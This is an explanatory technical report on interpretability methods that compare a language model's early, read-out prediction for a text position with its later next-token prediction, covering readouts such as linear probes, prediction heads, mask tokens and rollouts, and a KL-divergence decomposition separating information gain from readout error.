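# Comparing a language model's early and later predictions for the same position

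## What is compared, and what the comparison is meant to show

A language model writes a text piece by piece, and its internal state at each piece already carries information about later ones. Researchers can turn that information into a prediction for a later position, then compare it with the prediction made when the model reaches that position. The technique belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. People who use it mostly want to know whether a large gap between the two predictions means that the model has switched plans, or that it is about to write something false. The gap alone can't establish either, because the two predictions can differ for more ordinary reasons.

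### From text to probabilities

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", the model in the textbook's example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A token is a word or part of a word, and the next-token distribution lists the probability of every token the model could write next. English tokens are mostly whole words, but the textbook includes a German title by Einstein whose 12 words become 27 tokens, so it is safer to measure distances in tokens than in words.

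Inside the model, every token in the context has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model updates in a series of steps called layers. GPT-J-6B, the open model that Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, studied, has 28 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A layer does not replace the state it receives. It adds to it, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

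$$h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \Delta^{\text{attention}} + \Delta^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part works on the one position by itself. After the last layer, L, the model rescales the state (the "LN" below, for layer normalization) and multiplies it by a large table of numbers, the unembedding matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-J-6B has 50,400 of them. Out comes one score per token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

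$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) = \text{softmax}\big(W \, \text{LN}(h_t^{L})\big)$$

If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The model still has to choose a token, using a rule called the decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Pure sampling occasionally picks an absurd token, so some versions exclude the least likely ones. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the most likely tokens up to a set share of the total probability, such as 0.9. Course slides from the University of Washington illustrate three of these methods with continuations of "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding gives "the capital of France", nucleus sampling gives "known for its stunning architecture",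 and pure sampling gives "accordion Tuesday gravel", which exaggerates the risk.

In sampling, the model also divides every score by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. In the three-token example, the top token's probability is 0.67 at a temperature of 1, 0.87 at 0.5, and 0.51 at 2. A comparison of two predictions therefore has to use the same temperature for both, or part of the difference will come from the temperature.

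Once the model has chosen a token, it adds the token to the context and runs the whole computation again. After "So long and thanks for all", the textbook's model gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

### One position, two predictions

The comparison needs two predictions for the same position in the text. The two values for "the" in that example don't meet this requirement, because 0.33 is for the sixth word and 0.77 is for the seventh.

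The model has read or written the tokens x₁ to x_t, which form the prefix. The target position is t+k, where the horizon k is the number of tokens from the current one to the target. The later prediction, P, is the model's own next-token distribution once it has written everything before the target. The early prediction, Q, is a distribution for the same position, made earlier. A model that writes left to right outputs a distribution only for the next token, so when k is greater than 1, a researcher has to get Q from the hidden state with an added device called a readout.

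Pal and colleagues use the prefix "Madison Square Garden is located in", which GPT-J-6B continues with "New York City". With "in" as token t, "City" is at t+3. (Their numbering starts from zero at the next token, so a horizon of 3 is N=2 in their paper.) They report no probabilities for "City", so the numbers here are hypothetical. Out of 100 sampled continuations, 60 start with "New York", of which 45 go on with "City", 12 with a comma and 3 with something else. Another 20 start with "Manhattan, New", 15 start with "the heart of", and the other 5 vary. If the readout is also perfect, Q matches these shares. The model then writes "New York".

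| Token at position t+3 | Q, read at "in" | P, read after "New York" |
|---|---|---|
| City | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| comma | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| New | 0.20 | near 0 |
| of | 0.15 | near 0 |
| anything else | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The probability of "City" has risen from 0.45 to 0.75, although the probabilities the model assigns to whole continuations have not changed. Of the 60 continuations that start with "New York", 45 have "City" next, and 45 out of 60 is 0.75. The whole increase comes from the two tokens in between. If the sampled tokens had been "Manhattan" and a comma instead, P would have put nearly all its probability on "New", and its gap from the same Q would have been even larger, again with no change in the probabilities of whole continuations. A raw gap therefore combines the ordinary effect of new text with any other effects, and anyone who wants to interpret it has to separate them first.

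### What "early" can mean

In the Madison Square Garden case, Q is early because it comes from earlier in the text. The horizon k is at least 2. The model writes k−1 tokens between Q and P, so Q cannot depend on them.

Q can also come from an earlier layer. Here the target is the next token and the prefix is unchanged, but the researcher takes the hidden state from partway through the network. The simplest method, called the "logit lens", applies the final step, W and softmax, to that intermediate state. A teaching page from Northeastern University demonstrates it on "Miles Davis plays the". From earlier to later layers, the top prediction is "thing", then "jazz", then "horn" twice, and finally "trumpet". The text is the same at every layer, so any difference between Q and P must come either from the further computation or from the lens incorrectly decoding a state that was not yet ready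 for the final step.

A prediction can be early both in layer and in position. Pal and colleagues read predictions for several tokens ahead from every layer. For the prompt "Marty McFly from", the lower layers predict places such as Australia or Boston, while layer 25 predicts "Back to the Future" with strong confidence.

The comparison also applies to diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, predicting every remaining blank at each step. Q is the distribution for a blank at one step, and P is the distribution for the same blank at a later step. The model already produces both when it generates text, so it needs no special readout. The rest of the draft changes between the two steps, possibly on both sides of the blank.

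These differences affect what a gap between Q and P means. Text that arrives between Q and P should change a sensible prediction, as "New York" did. No text arrives between two layers, so new text can't explain a gap between their predictions.

### How this differs from self-consistency

Self-consistency, a well-known method that is easily confused with this one, compares a model's answers across repeated attempts at the same question. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sample many reasoned solutions to each question and take the most common answer. In one example, a word problem about eggs, two of three sampled solutions reach 18 dollars by different routes and the third goes wrong, so the method returns 18. With 40 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school maths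 problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method is still a common baseline. *PoTRE* (2026) uses it with 8 and 16 samples, and where the answers are free-form and no two match word for word, a further model call decides which answer is the most common in substance.

All of this concerns where separate runs end up, whereas comparing Q with P concerns one position within a single run, at two moments. The size of the gap between Q and P need not match how much the samples disagree. If a model is asked to call heads or tails at random, its early and later predictions may both be an even split, so the gap is zero even though the samples disagree half the time. Conversely, a model might reach 18 in all 40 samples even though the gap is wide, because nothing in its hidden states pointed to 18 before it had done the arithmetic.

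The boundary gets less clear with consistency inside the network. In *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of consistency: between finished responses, between the tokens that different decoding methods select, and between latent states, meaning the network's internal activity. Self-consistency is the first kind. To illustrate, they had Llama-3-8B-Instruct count the full stops in a short string of punctuation. Five sampled responses, with reasoning written out, gave 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Five decoding methods gave 4, 4, 3, 4 and 4. For the latent states, they switched off all but one of the attention heads in a single layer (the parallel units that make up its attention part) and noted the model's top answer. The two heads they tried in the bottom layer gave 0 and 0, two in a middle layer gave 5 and 4, and two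 near the top gave 4 and 4.

That last test damages the network and then runs it to the end. It sounds similar to using a logit lens, but a logit lens reads a prediction partway through the layers without changing the run.

Liang and colleagues interpret these results as an hourglass, with scattered answers in the lower layers, agreement at the decoding stage, and scattered answers again in the responses. I would not put much weight on one query, and the evidence for the upper half of the hourglass is weaker than the image suggests, because four out of five answers agree at both stages.

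The two sets are equally consistent by the survey's entropy measure, but the majority answer changes from 4 to 3. Liang and colleagues suggest that the model forms a first judgement before it writes anything and that its own words then interfere with that judgement. Their claim is about an early and a later prediction, but they compared separate runs and never read the same position twice within one run.

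### Changed plans and coming errors

Even if a model's words can overturn its first judgement, a difference between Q and P is not enough to show a changed plan. A changed plan is a shift away from a future token or answer that the model represented earlier and that was already shaping the text. A hidden state at "in" may predict "City" merely because the topic makes the word likely, without that expectation having influenced the words before "City". *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes this kind of prediction from planning. It accepts that hidden states are somewhat predictive of later output, then examines whether models deliberately prepare information for later tokens. It finds that smaller language models do not do so to a significant extent, with signs that larger ones do.

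The other hope is that a gap between the early and later predictions warns of an error, particularly a hallucination. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace that term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then used it for any claim that the source document does not support, even a true one, and many now use it for factual errors. Whether a reply counts as a hallucination can depend on the definition. For example, if a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address, the reply contradicts the passage but is correct about the world. Liu and colleagues conclude that an evaluation must state what it treats as true and which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

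Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent content that is factually inaccurate or lacks the support of external evidence. This report uses a similar working definition, in which a hallucination is a fluent statement by the model that is false or unsupported by its source. This excludes some of a model's errors, such as misspellings.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) tries to detect hallucinations from how the next-token distribution changes between layers. It compares the direction of each change with that of the previous one using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for a full reversal. The method treats a similarity below a set threshold as a sign of hallucination. Some changes in direction must be harmless, though, since the leading word for Miles Davis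 changed three times before ending at "trumpet", which is right.

A gap compares the model's predictions with each other, while a hallucination is a mismatch between the model's output and something outside it, so a link between the two has to be shown with evidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) includes a case where the link could easily fail. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. Sampling several answers exposes this kind of guess. But a model that has not learned a date may spread its probability over many dates in both its early and later predictions, which will then look much alike whichever wrong date it writes. Kalai and colleagues argue that gaps in the training data make such errors likely. If 20% of birthday facts appear there exactly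 once, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. A falsehood that the model has learned firmly could be even harder to catch, because the early and later predictions would agree on it, and so would the samples.

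## Reading out a prediction several tokens ahead

To get Q for a horizon of two or more, a researcher can train a small decoder on the hidden states, use extra prediction heads, append placeholder tokens to the prompt, or let the model write many continuations and count which tokens appear at the target position. These methods need very different amounts of compute, but whether the readout receives the tokens between the current one and the target matters more for interpreting a gap between the early and later predictions.

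### Decoding a single hidden state

Pal and colleagues built Future Lens to find out how much information about upcoming text a single hidden state contains. They tried to recover GPT-J-6B's predictions for each of the next four tokens from its hidden state at one token and one layer.

Their simplest readout is a linear map, which multiplies the state by a table of learned weights. One version turns the state's 4,096 numbers directly into scores for all 50,400 tokens, which takes about 206 million weights. Another version, with only about 17 million weights, estimates the last-layer state the model will have just before it outputs the target token, then applies the model's own unembedding matrix. For "Madison Square Garden is located in", this map takes the state at "in" and should return the last-layer state at "New", which the unembedding matrix turns into "York". Pal and colleagues trained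 a separate map for every layer and horizon on 100,000 tokens from the Pile, the large text collection used to train GPT-J.

A transplant needs no training. The researchers run the model on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and replace the hidden state of its last token with that of "in". If the model then writes "New York City", the information must have come from the transplanted state, because nothing in the new prompt suggests it. Some prompts work better than others, so they tried four.

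The learned soft prompt replaces those words with ten vectors that don't correspond to any real tokens. Training adjusts these vectors so that the model's output after the transplant matches its output in the original context as closely as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. Pal and colleagues trained one soft prompt per layer on 10,000 tokens.

Both kinds of transplant use extra input that the linear maps do not. When the target is "City", the researchers add "New York" after the transplanted state, so the model predicts from two real tokens as well as the state.

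The table gives results at layer 14 for a horizon of two. Each figure is the percentage of test positions where the readout's top token was also GPT-J's top token. The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by how common short and longer tokens are in the test set.

| Readout | Prefix ends in a token under 4 characters | Prefix ends in a longer token | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
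| Linear map to vocabulary | 26.5 | 23.9 | 25 |
| Linear map to future hidden state | 24.9 | 24.4 | 25 |
| Transplant, fixed prompt | 21.8 | 18.0 | 20 |
| Transplant, learned prompt | 46.9 | 52.1 | 49 |

A bigram baseline, which predicts from counts of adjacent tokens in 900,000 documents, scored 20.1%. The fixed prompts did no better at layer 14, but the learned prompt does best at that layer, and the other readouts may peak at different ones.

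The "more than 48% accuracy" in the paper's abstract is for the learned prompt at its best layer, apparently at a horizon of two, judging by the averages above. Accuracy here means how often the readout's top choice matched GPT-J's, even when GPT-J's was wrong. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably favours predictable text. They credit the learned prompt's lead over the linear maps to the model's own layers, which process the transplanted state, but the learned prompt had also received the real token just before the target, which probably helped. A matching top token also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the distribution is right, and the gap between Q and P depends on the whole distribution.

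Accuracy fell slowly with distance. For names several tokens long, it was 44%, 42% and 37% at horizons of two, three and four, which Pal and colleagues call similar to the overall results or slightly lower. Accuracy depended much more on how sure the model was. At a horizon of two, it was 26% where the model gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% where it gave at least 90%. The learned prompt worked best on the middle layers, whereas next-token accuracy peaks at the last layer, so the best layer for Q comes before the one that produces P.

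Any trained readout can also learn to make the prediction itself instead of extracting one from the state. For example, a linear map that detects "New" in the state could have learned that "York" often follows it. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* warns that probes overestimate what a state contains when this happens, and that their results may mean little without a baseline.

A readout that beats its baseline may still not have found anything the model prepared for later tokens. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined linear maps for reading out predictions up to five tokens ahead in Google's Gemma 2. At every distance, the maps relied most on features that directly serve the next prediction, whereas they should have relied most on features meant for later tokens if the model stored those specially. The paper concludes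 that look-ahead comes from neighbouring positions needing similar features, not from implicit planning.

Some techniques detect future words without giving a Q. The Jacobian lens, from the Transformer Circuits Thread, finds a direction in the hidden state for each token in the vocabulary. This direction encodes the model's potential to output that token in the future but doesn't specify the position, so there is no P to compare it with.

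### Prediction heads

Many recent models have a built-in readout for upcoming tokens because developers train them with multi-token prediction. In this method, additional output modules called heads learn to predict several upcoming tokens from each position. This gives the model more to learn from and can also speed up text generation through speculative decoding. The heads draft a few tokens with little compute, then the main model checks them all in one run and keeps those before the first one it rejects.

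Raschka's online guide to the technique describes two designs. In the original, parallel heads all work from the same hidden state. One predicts the next token, another the token after that, and so on, and no head receives the others' predictions. The open model DeepSeek-V3 instead has a sequential module, which combines the main model's hidden state with the token at t+1 to predict the token at t+2. Further modules can continue the chain, each taking in one more token.

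Ankner, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra*, draw the same contrast for heads that researchers add to a finished model. It comes down to the inputs:

$$\text{parallel:}\quad Q_{t+k} = f_k(h_t)$$

$$\text{sequential:}\quad Q_{t+k} = f_k(h_t,\, x_{t+1}, \ldots, x_{t+k-1})$$

In the Madison Square Garden example, a perfect parallel head at "in" gives "City" a probability of 0.45, and the model gives it 0.75 after "New York", so there is a gap even though the head has no error. A perfect sequential module receives "New York" and also gives 0.75, so its gap is zero.

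Now suppose a real sequential module gives 0.55. Both predictions already take the new text into account, so the difference must come from the computation. DeepSeek's module puts the new token through one transformer layer of its own, while the main model puts it through the whole network. The Multiple Token Divergence measure uses this kind of comparison. A sequential module is therefore the right tool for studying the effect of further computation on a prediction, and a parallel head is the right one for the effect of new text.

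This works only if the module receives the tokens the model wrote. In speculative decoding, it normally receives its own drafts instead. If the module drafted "Manhattan" and the model wrote "New", Q and P would be predictions about different texts.

Ankner and colleagues measured how much the intermediate tokens help. They kept three sizes of the chat model Vicuna frozen, trained parallel and sequential heads on each, and counted the tokens each model accepted per step. Sequential heads increased that number by up to 0.46.

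Heads have another complication, which is what they learned to predict. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, splits the training signal for a head into two parts. With x standing for the token in the training text (1 for that token, 0 for all others), the signal is

$$Q - x = (Q - P) + (P - x)$$

The first bracket pulls the head towards the model's own later prediction. The rest, P − x, is the model's own error plus the randomness of which token the text contained. Teoh removed P − x from the training of the heads in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, and drafts from these heads sped up text generation more than drafts from standard heads did.

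Most large models still have heads trained on the text alone, according to Teoh, although Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has a later training phase that aligns its heads with the main model. A standard head therefore estimates what usually comes next in similar text, which can differ from what this model will write. That difference would show up in the gap between the early and later predictions.

### Placeholder tokens

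In *Your LLM Knows the Future*, Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025) got predictions several tokens ahead from an ordinary model by adding dashes to the end of the prompt. The model outputs a distribution at every position, including the dashes. After "what is two plus two?", each token of "two plus two equals four" ranked among the top 200 at the corresponding dash. That is far better than chance in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but much too imprecise for a usable Q.

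The researchers, who work at Apple, then trained the model to fill in special mask tokens, which brought the correct tokens into the top 10. They used small extra weight matrices, A and B, with a switch:

$$y = Wx + I \cdot ABx$$

Here W is the model's original weight matrix for one step of the computation, x is the input, and I is 1 at a mask token and 0 elsewhere. Ordinary tokens pass through the original model unchanged. This helps the comparison because training the readout can't alter P. Tulu3-8B, an open model, was trained with this method to predict eight additional tokens.

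The system also has a small "sampler" network, which picks each token using the mask's hidden state and the token picked just before it. The sampler makes the drafts more coherent, but it also makes Q depend on that preceding token rather than on the prefix alone.

One part of the training penalizes the squared distance between the mask's hidden state and the state that the model will have when it reaches the position. If several continuations are possible, this penalty is smallest when the mask's state is the average of their states. The distribution that the model decodes from that average state is generally not the average of the distributions it decodes from each state, so the penalty could introduce an error.

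In *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing*, Goel, Gagrani and colleagues (2026) predict several tokens ahead without additional training. Their mask token is the average of the input embeddings of the prompt's tokens, and they update it slightly as the text grows. They tested it on frozen Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with one or two masks, giving horizons of two and three tokens.

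In the later layers of Llama3.2-3B, the cosine similarity between the mask's hidden state and that of the real token at the same position reached about 0.45 when the model went on to accept the draft, and levelled off near 0.35 when it didn't. The masks often predict a repeat of the previous token, so the system replaces such repeats with the next best candidate. That is a sensible fix for drafting text, but in a comparison with P, the repeats are a readout error because they take up probability that belongs to other tokens.

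### Rollouts as the reference

A rollout is a continuation that the model writes from the prefix under its normal sampling settings. Sampling many of them and counting the tokens at the target position gives the rollout marginal, which is what a perfect readout of the prefix would return. Writing v for one possible run of tokens between the prefix and the target, the marginal probability of a token y is

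$$R(y) = \sum_{v} P(v \mid \text{prefix}) \; P(y \mid \text{prefix}, v)$$

In the running example, only "New York" leads to "City", so R is 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. In practice, there are too many values of v to sum over, because at a horizon of three, GPT-J's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion two-token sequences.

Sampling gets around this at the price of some noise. With n rollouts, the standard error is

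$$\sqrt{R(1-R)/n}$$

If a token's true probability is 0.45, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.05 with 100 rollouts and 0.005 with 10,000. Rollouts can miss rare tokens entirely. A token with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 rollouts.

If the model's probabilities are available, a better method than counting is to stop each rollout just before the target and average the model's next-token distributions there. A rollout that starts with "New York" then contributes 0.75 for "City" and 0.20 for the comma, instead of a single token.

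For a horizon of two, it may be enough to follow the most likely next tokens. If they cover 95% of the probability, the computed probability of any token is at most 0.05 too low. To check such branches efficiently, Ankner and colleagues pack a tree of candidate continuations into one input and restrict attention so that each token attends only to its own branch. One run of the model then gives the probabilities for all the branches.

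Rollouts take far more compute than a linear map. A thousand rollouts at a horizon of eight means generating about 8,000 tokens to get one Q, while a linear map needs a single multiplication. In practice, rollouts are useful for checking a faster readout on a sample of positions. If the readout gives "City" a probability of 0.30 and the rollouts give 0.45, the difference of 0.15 is readout error (apart from sampling noise), and it would distort every later comparison with P.

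But rollouts can't replace a readout for every purpose, because they show what the model would go on to write, including anything it computes while generating the continuation. A token can therefore appear in every rollout without being present in the hidden state at the end of the prefix.

### How fast accuracy falls with distance

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested look-ahead on ordinary text as a control for an experiment on rhyme. They had three models, from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, continue 1,200 sequences from the Pile with greedy decoding. They then trained linear probes on 1,000 of the sequences to predict the token k places ahead from the hidden state, and tested them on the other 200, which gave about 21,000 predictions. A prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five.

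Accuracy fell with every increase in k, the number of tokens ahead. At k = 8, it overlapped with the accuracy of a baseline that uses only token frequency, at every layer of all three models.

With greedy decoding, the prefix completely determines the continuation, so a perfect readout would be right at any distance. Accuracy must therefore decline with distance because either the hidden state doesn't contain the later token yet or a linear probe can't extract it.

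The experiment doesn't settle which. The probes map a state to the full vocabulary, so they have a very large number of weights, and 1,000 sequences is little data to train them on. The same kind of probe did far better at about eight tokens ahead when the target was a rhyme, so that distance isn't a fixed limit. For general text, though, a linear readout eight tokens ahead would mostly return word frequencies, and its gap from P would be large at almost every position.

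Prediction heads give different results. In *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model at Tencent with four sequential heads. The table shows how often the main model accepted the heads' drafts on AGIEval, a set of questions from standardized exams. The "distilled" heads were also trained to match the main model's predictions.

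| Horizon | Accepted, of drafts checked (%) | Accepted, of all drafts (%) | Accepted, of all drafts, distilled heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.9 | 81.9 | 85.9 |
| 3 | 81.6 | 66.8 | 72.0 |
| 4 | 81.2 | 54.3 | 61.3 |
| 5 | 83.8 | 45.5 | 53.0 |

The acceptance rate for checked drafts hardly changes with distance. The main model checks a draft only if it accepted all the earlier ones, so each head works from tokens that turned out to be right. Some of this flatness is a selection effect, since a run of accepted drafts is more likely in easy text. The rate for all drafts falls because the chances multiply (0.819 × 0.816 = 0.668).

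The falling column also gives a lower bound on how accurately the heads can predict from the prefix alone. They draft through the fifth token without outside help, and the whole run is right 45.5% of the time, so the fifth token is right at least that often. Drafting step by step therefore looks much more accurate than predicting the target directly with a linear probe, although exam questions and Pile text may not be equally predictable.

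The results depend heavily on the head. When Zhao and colleagues copied a single trained head to cover later positions, without further training, acceptance of all drafts at the third head dropped to 0.6%, compared with 26.7% for a distilled head. *CHERRY* (Kwon and Park, 2026), a preprint from the company TeamSparta, reports acceptance of 0.327, 0.103 and 0.047 at horizons of one, two and three for its own head. It presents these figures only as a diagnostic of one component, so they are limited evidence about heads in general.

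### Choosing a readout

If a model has open weights and heads trained to predict several tokens ahead, those heads are the obvious choice for short horizons. Teoh lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained this way. The software used to load a model may not run these heads, however. Raschka notes that loading Qwen3-Next in the common Hugging Face Transformers library does not activate them.

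DeepSeek-V3 has one extra module, which reaches a horizon of two, and Step 3.5 Flash has three, which reach a horizon of four. These modules are all sequential, so they don't directly give a Q that depends only on the prefix. At a horizon of two, a researcher can get such a Q by running the module once for each likely next token and averaging the outputs, weighted by the model's probabilities for those tokens.

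For an open-weights model without prediction heads, the masks of Goel and colleagues give a quick look at its predictions two and three tokens ahead. A careful measurement needs a trained readout, either a linear map or a set of prediction heads on the frozen model. Ankner and colleagues trained their heads on a public set of chat conversations, using eight GPUs.

A readout is best trained on text sampled from the model, with the model's own later distributions as the target. The best possible readout of the prefix is then the rollout marginal. The trained readout should beat word frequencies and a bigram baseline on new text, and agree with rollouts on a sample of positions, before anyone interprets its gap from P. Future Lens's learned prompt is another option, but it receives the intermediate tokens, so its gap has to be interpreted like that of a sequential module.

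A researcher who can only sample from the model has to use rollouts. The service must let the researcher fix the text up to a chosen point and continue from there, with the same temperature each time. If it doesn't return probabilities, the researcher has to estimate P from a second set of samples, drawn from the longer prefix, which adds sampling noise to P as well. There is no readout error, because both predictions come from the complete model. Apart from sampling noise, the gap between them comes entirely from the tokens written in between, so it can show how those tokens changed the likely continuation but not whether the model had represented a different one beforehand.

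## Measuring the gap and working out how much of it is normal

Q and P are both lists of probabilities, so comparing them requires a rule that turns two lists into one number. Text written between the two predictions should change the probabilities, so a researcher also needs to know how large that number would be if nothing were wrong. With the most common rule, Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the researcher can calculate this expected amount and subtract it.

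### Four measures

KL divergence takes the logarithm of how many times more probable each token has become, and averages these logarithms using the later probabilities as weights:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \, \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the Madison Square Garden example, "City" and the comma each become 1.67 times as probable after "New York", and the divergence is 0.46 nats.

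KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal. It is infinite if Q assigns zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability under P, as *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures* (2018) sets out. A softmax never returns an exact zero, but estimates from counting tokens in rollouts often contain zeros, which is another reason to average the model's distributions instead.

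KL(P‖Q) weights each token by its probability in P, the better-informed prediction, and the method below for separating normal from abnormal gaps works only with P first. KL(Q‖P) would be very large here, because "New" and "of" had a combined probability of 0.35 in Q and have almost none in P.

Jensen-Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry. It averages P and Q into a third distribution, takes the KL divergence of P and of Q from that average, and averages the two results. It lies between 0 and about 0.69 nats (the natural logarithm of 2), so a single odd token can't make it arbitrarily large.

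Top-1 agreement only records whether Q and P have the same most probable token. The last measure is the probability that Q gave to the token the model eventually wrote. The table applies all four measures to two continuations from the example, treating "near 0" as zero.

| Measure | "New York", then "City" | "Manhattan,", then "New" |
|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q), nats | 0.46 | 1.61 |
| Jensen-Shannon, nats | 0.15 | 0.42 |
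| Same top token | yes | no |
| Early probability of the written token | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Top-1 agreement is easy to understand but crude. It counts two predictions as agreeing when the probability of the top token, "City", rises from 0.45 to 0.75, but as disagreeing when two tokens at 0.51 and 0.49 swap places, a shift of less than 0.001 nats.

A different weakness of the early probability of the written token is that it depends partly on luck. When a model calls heads or tails at random, Q and P are identical, but the early probability of the written token is still only 0.5. The negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over tokens sampled from P, equals KL(P‖Q) plus the entropy of P, which measures how uncertain the later prediction still is. *Generalized Measures of Anticipation and Responsivity in Online Language Processing* (2024) makes a related distinction for human reading between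 "anticipatory" measures, such as the entropy of Q, which depend only on the context, and "responsive" measures, which depend on which word then appears.

None of the four accounts for meaning. If Q gives "film" 0.9 and "movie" 0.1, and P reverses these probabilities, the KL divergence is 1.76 nats, more than either value in the table. Tokenization causes a similar problem. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Drift to Coherence* that the answers "AA" can be two tokens or one, depending on the tokenizer and the context. Words can also shift position. "City" comes two tokens later in "Manhattan, New York City" than in "New York City", so a comparison at t+3 shows a large change even though both continuations name the same city.

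Grouping equivalent tokens before the comparison solves the first problem. Adding the probabilities of "film" and "movie" reduces that gap to zero, and merging tokens never increases a KL divergence. Kim and colleagues avoid the tokenization problem by using multiple-choice questions and having the model write one letter per line. Open-ended text has no fixed list of answers, and grouping tokens at one position doesn't account for words that move to another position.

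### Separating new information from readout error

In a hypothetical example, the prefix is "They spent the weekend in". The model writes "romantic" with probability 0.6 or "ancient" with probability 0.4, and then names a city. It gives "Paris" probability 0.9 after "romantic" and 0.2 after "ancient", with the remaining probability on "Rome" in both cases. The rollout marginal, now written M, gives "Paris" probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

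Suppose the readout is perfect, so Q also gives "Paris" 0.62. The gap is then 0.20 nats after "romantic" and 0.37 after "ancient", or 0.27 on average. As in the Madison Square Garden example, the gap comes entirely from the new text.

The same reasoning works for any model and any horizon. Let v be the tokens between the prefix and the target, p(v) their probability, and P_v the later prediction after them. Inserting M splits each logarithm in two:

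$$\ln \frac{P_v(y)}{Q(y)} = \ln \frac{P_v(y)}{M(y)} + \ln \frac{M(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The last logarithm doesn't depend on v. When it is averaged over all the possible continuations, the weights P_v(y) therefore average to M(y), which leaves

$$\sum_v p(v)\,\text{KL}(P_v \| Q) = \underbrace{\sum_v p(v)\,\text{KL}(P_v \| M)}_{\text{information gain}} + \underbrace{\text{KL}(M \| Q)}_{\text{readout error}}$$

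Melbourne, Talukdar and colleagues (2018) prove this in *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures*, where they call it the compensation identity. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026), an economics paper, has a short proof of the same result under the name "golden formula".

If the readout gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.62, the readout error is 0.09 nats and the average gap rises to 0.35 (0.269 + 0.086, before rounding).

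| Token in between | Probability | Later probability of "Paris" | Gap if Q gives 0.62 | Gap if Q gives 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| romantic | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| ancient | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Average | | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

After "romantic", the faulty readout has a much smaller gap than the perfect one, because its error happens to move the early prediction closer to the later one. A small gap at one position is therefore not evidence that a readout is good. Only the average gap separates into the two parts.

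No readout limited to the prefix can therefore have an average gap below the information gain, and only M reaches this minimum. In the example, an average gap of 0.10 would mean that the readout had received the word in between or that the sample was too small.

Information gain also equals the entropy of M minus the average entropy of the later predictions. In the example, that is 0.66 − 0.40, which comes to 0.27 when calculated from the unrounded terms. Information gain cannot exceed the entropy of the tokens in between, which is 0.67 here. Melbourne and colleagues prove a tighter limit, which for two branches is that entropy times the difference between their predictions. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 for "Paris", the difference is 0.7 and the limit is 0.47.

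These limits are useful before you run any rollouts. If the model is 99% sure of the one token in between, and that token has only two candidates, its entropy is at most 0.056 nats. An average gap of 0.2 nats at such positions must then be mostly readout error.

### Where incoherence can appear

M equals the average of the later predictions by construction. Kim and colleagues state the same equality for a model that answers a question repeatedly. It holds even for a model that contradicts itself in every paragraph, as long as the model samples each token from the distribution it outputs. Comparing M with P therefore can't show that a model is incoherent.

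Incoherence can appear only between the rollouts and a separate readout, such as a probe on the hidden state. If the probe gives "Paris" 0.80 and the rollouts give 0.62, the probe may be inaccurate, or the hidden state may favour "Paris" more strongly than the model's eventual behaviour does. Both count as "readout error" in the identity. Telling them apart requires intervening on the hidden state, which belongs with the evidence for changed plans.

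The identity also requires the tokens in between to follow the probabilities used to calculate M. Greedy decoding violates this because it always writes "romantic". A readout that correctly gives "Paris" 0.62 then has a gap of 0.20 every time, while the faulty readout, which gives 0.80, has a gap of only 0.04. The faulty readout looks better because greedy decoding never produces the continuations where that readout does badly.

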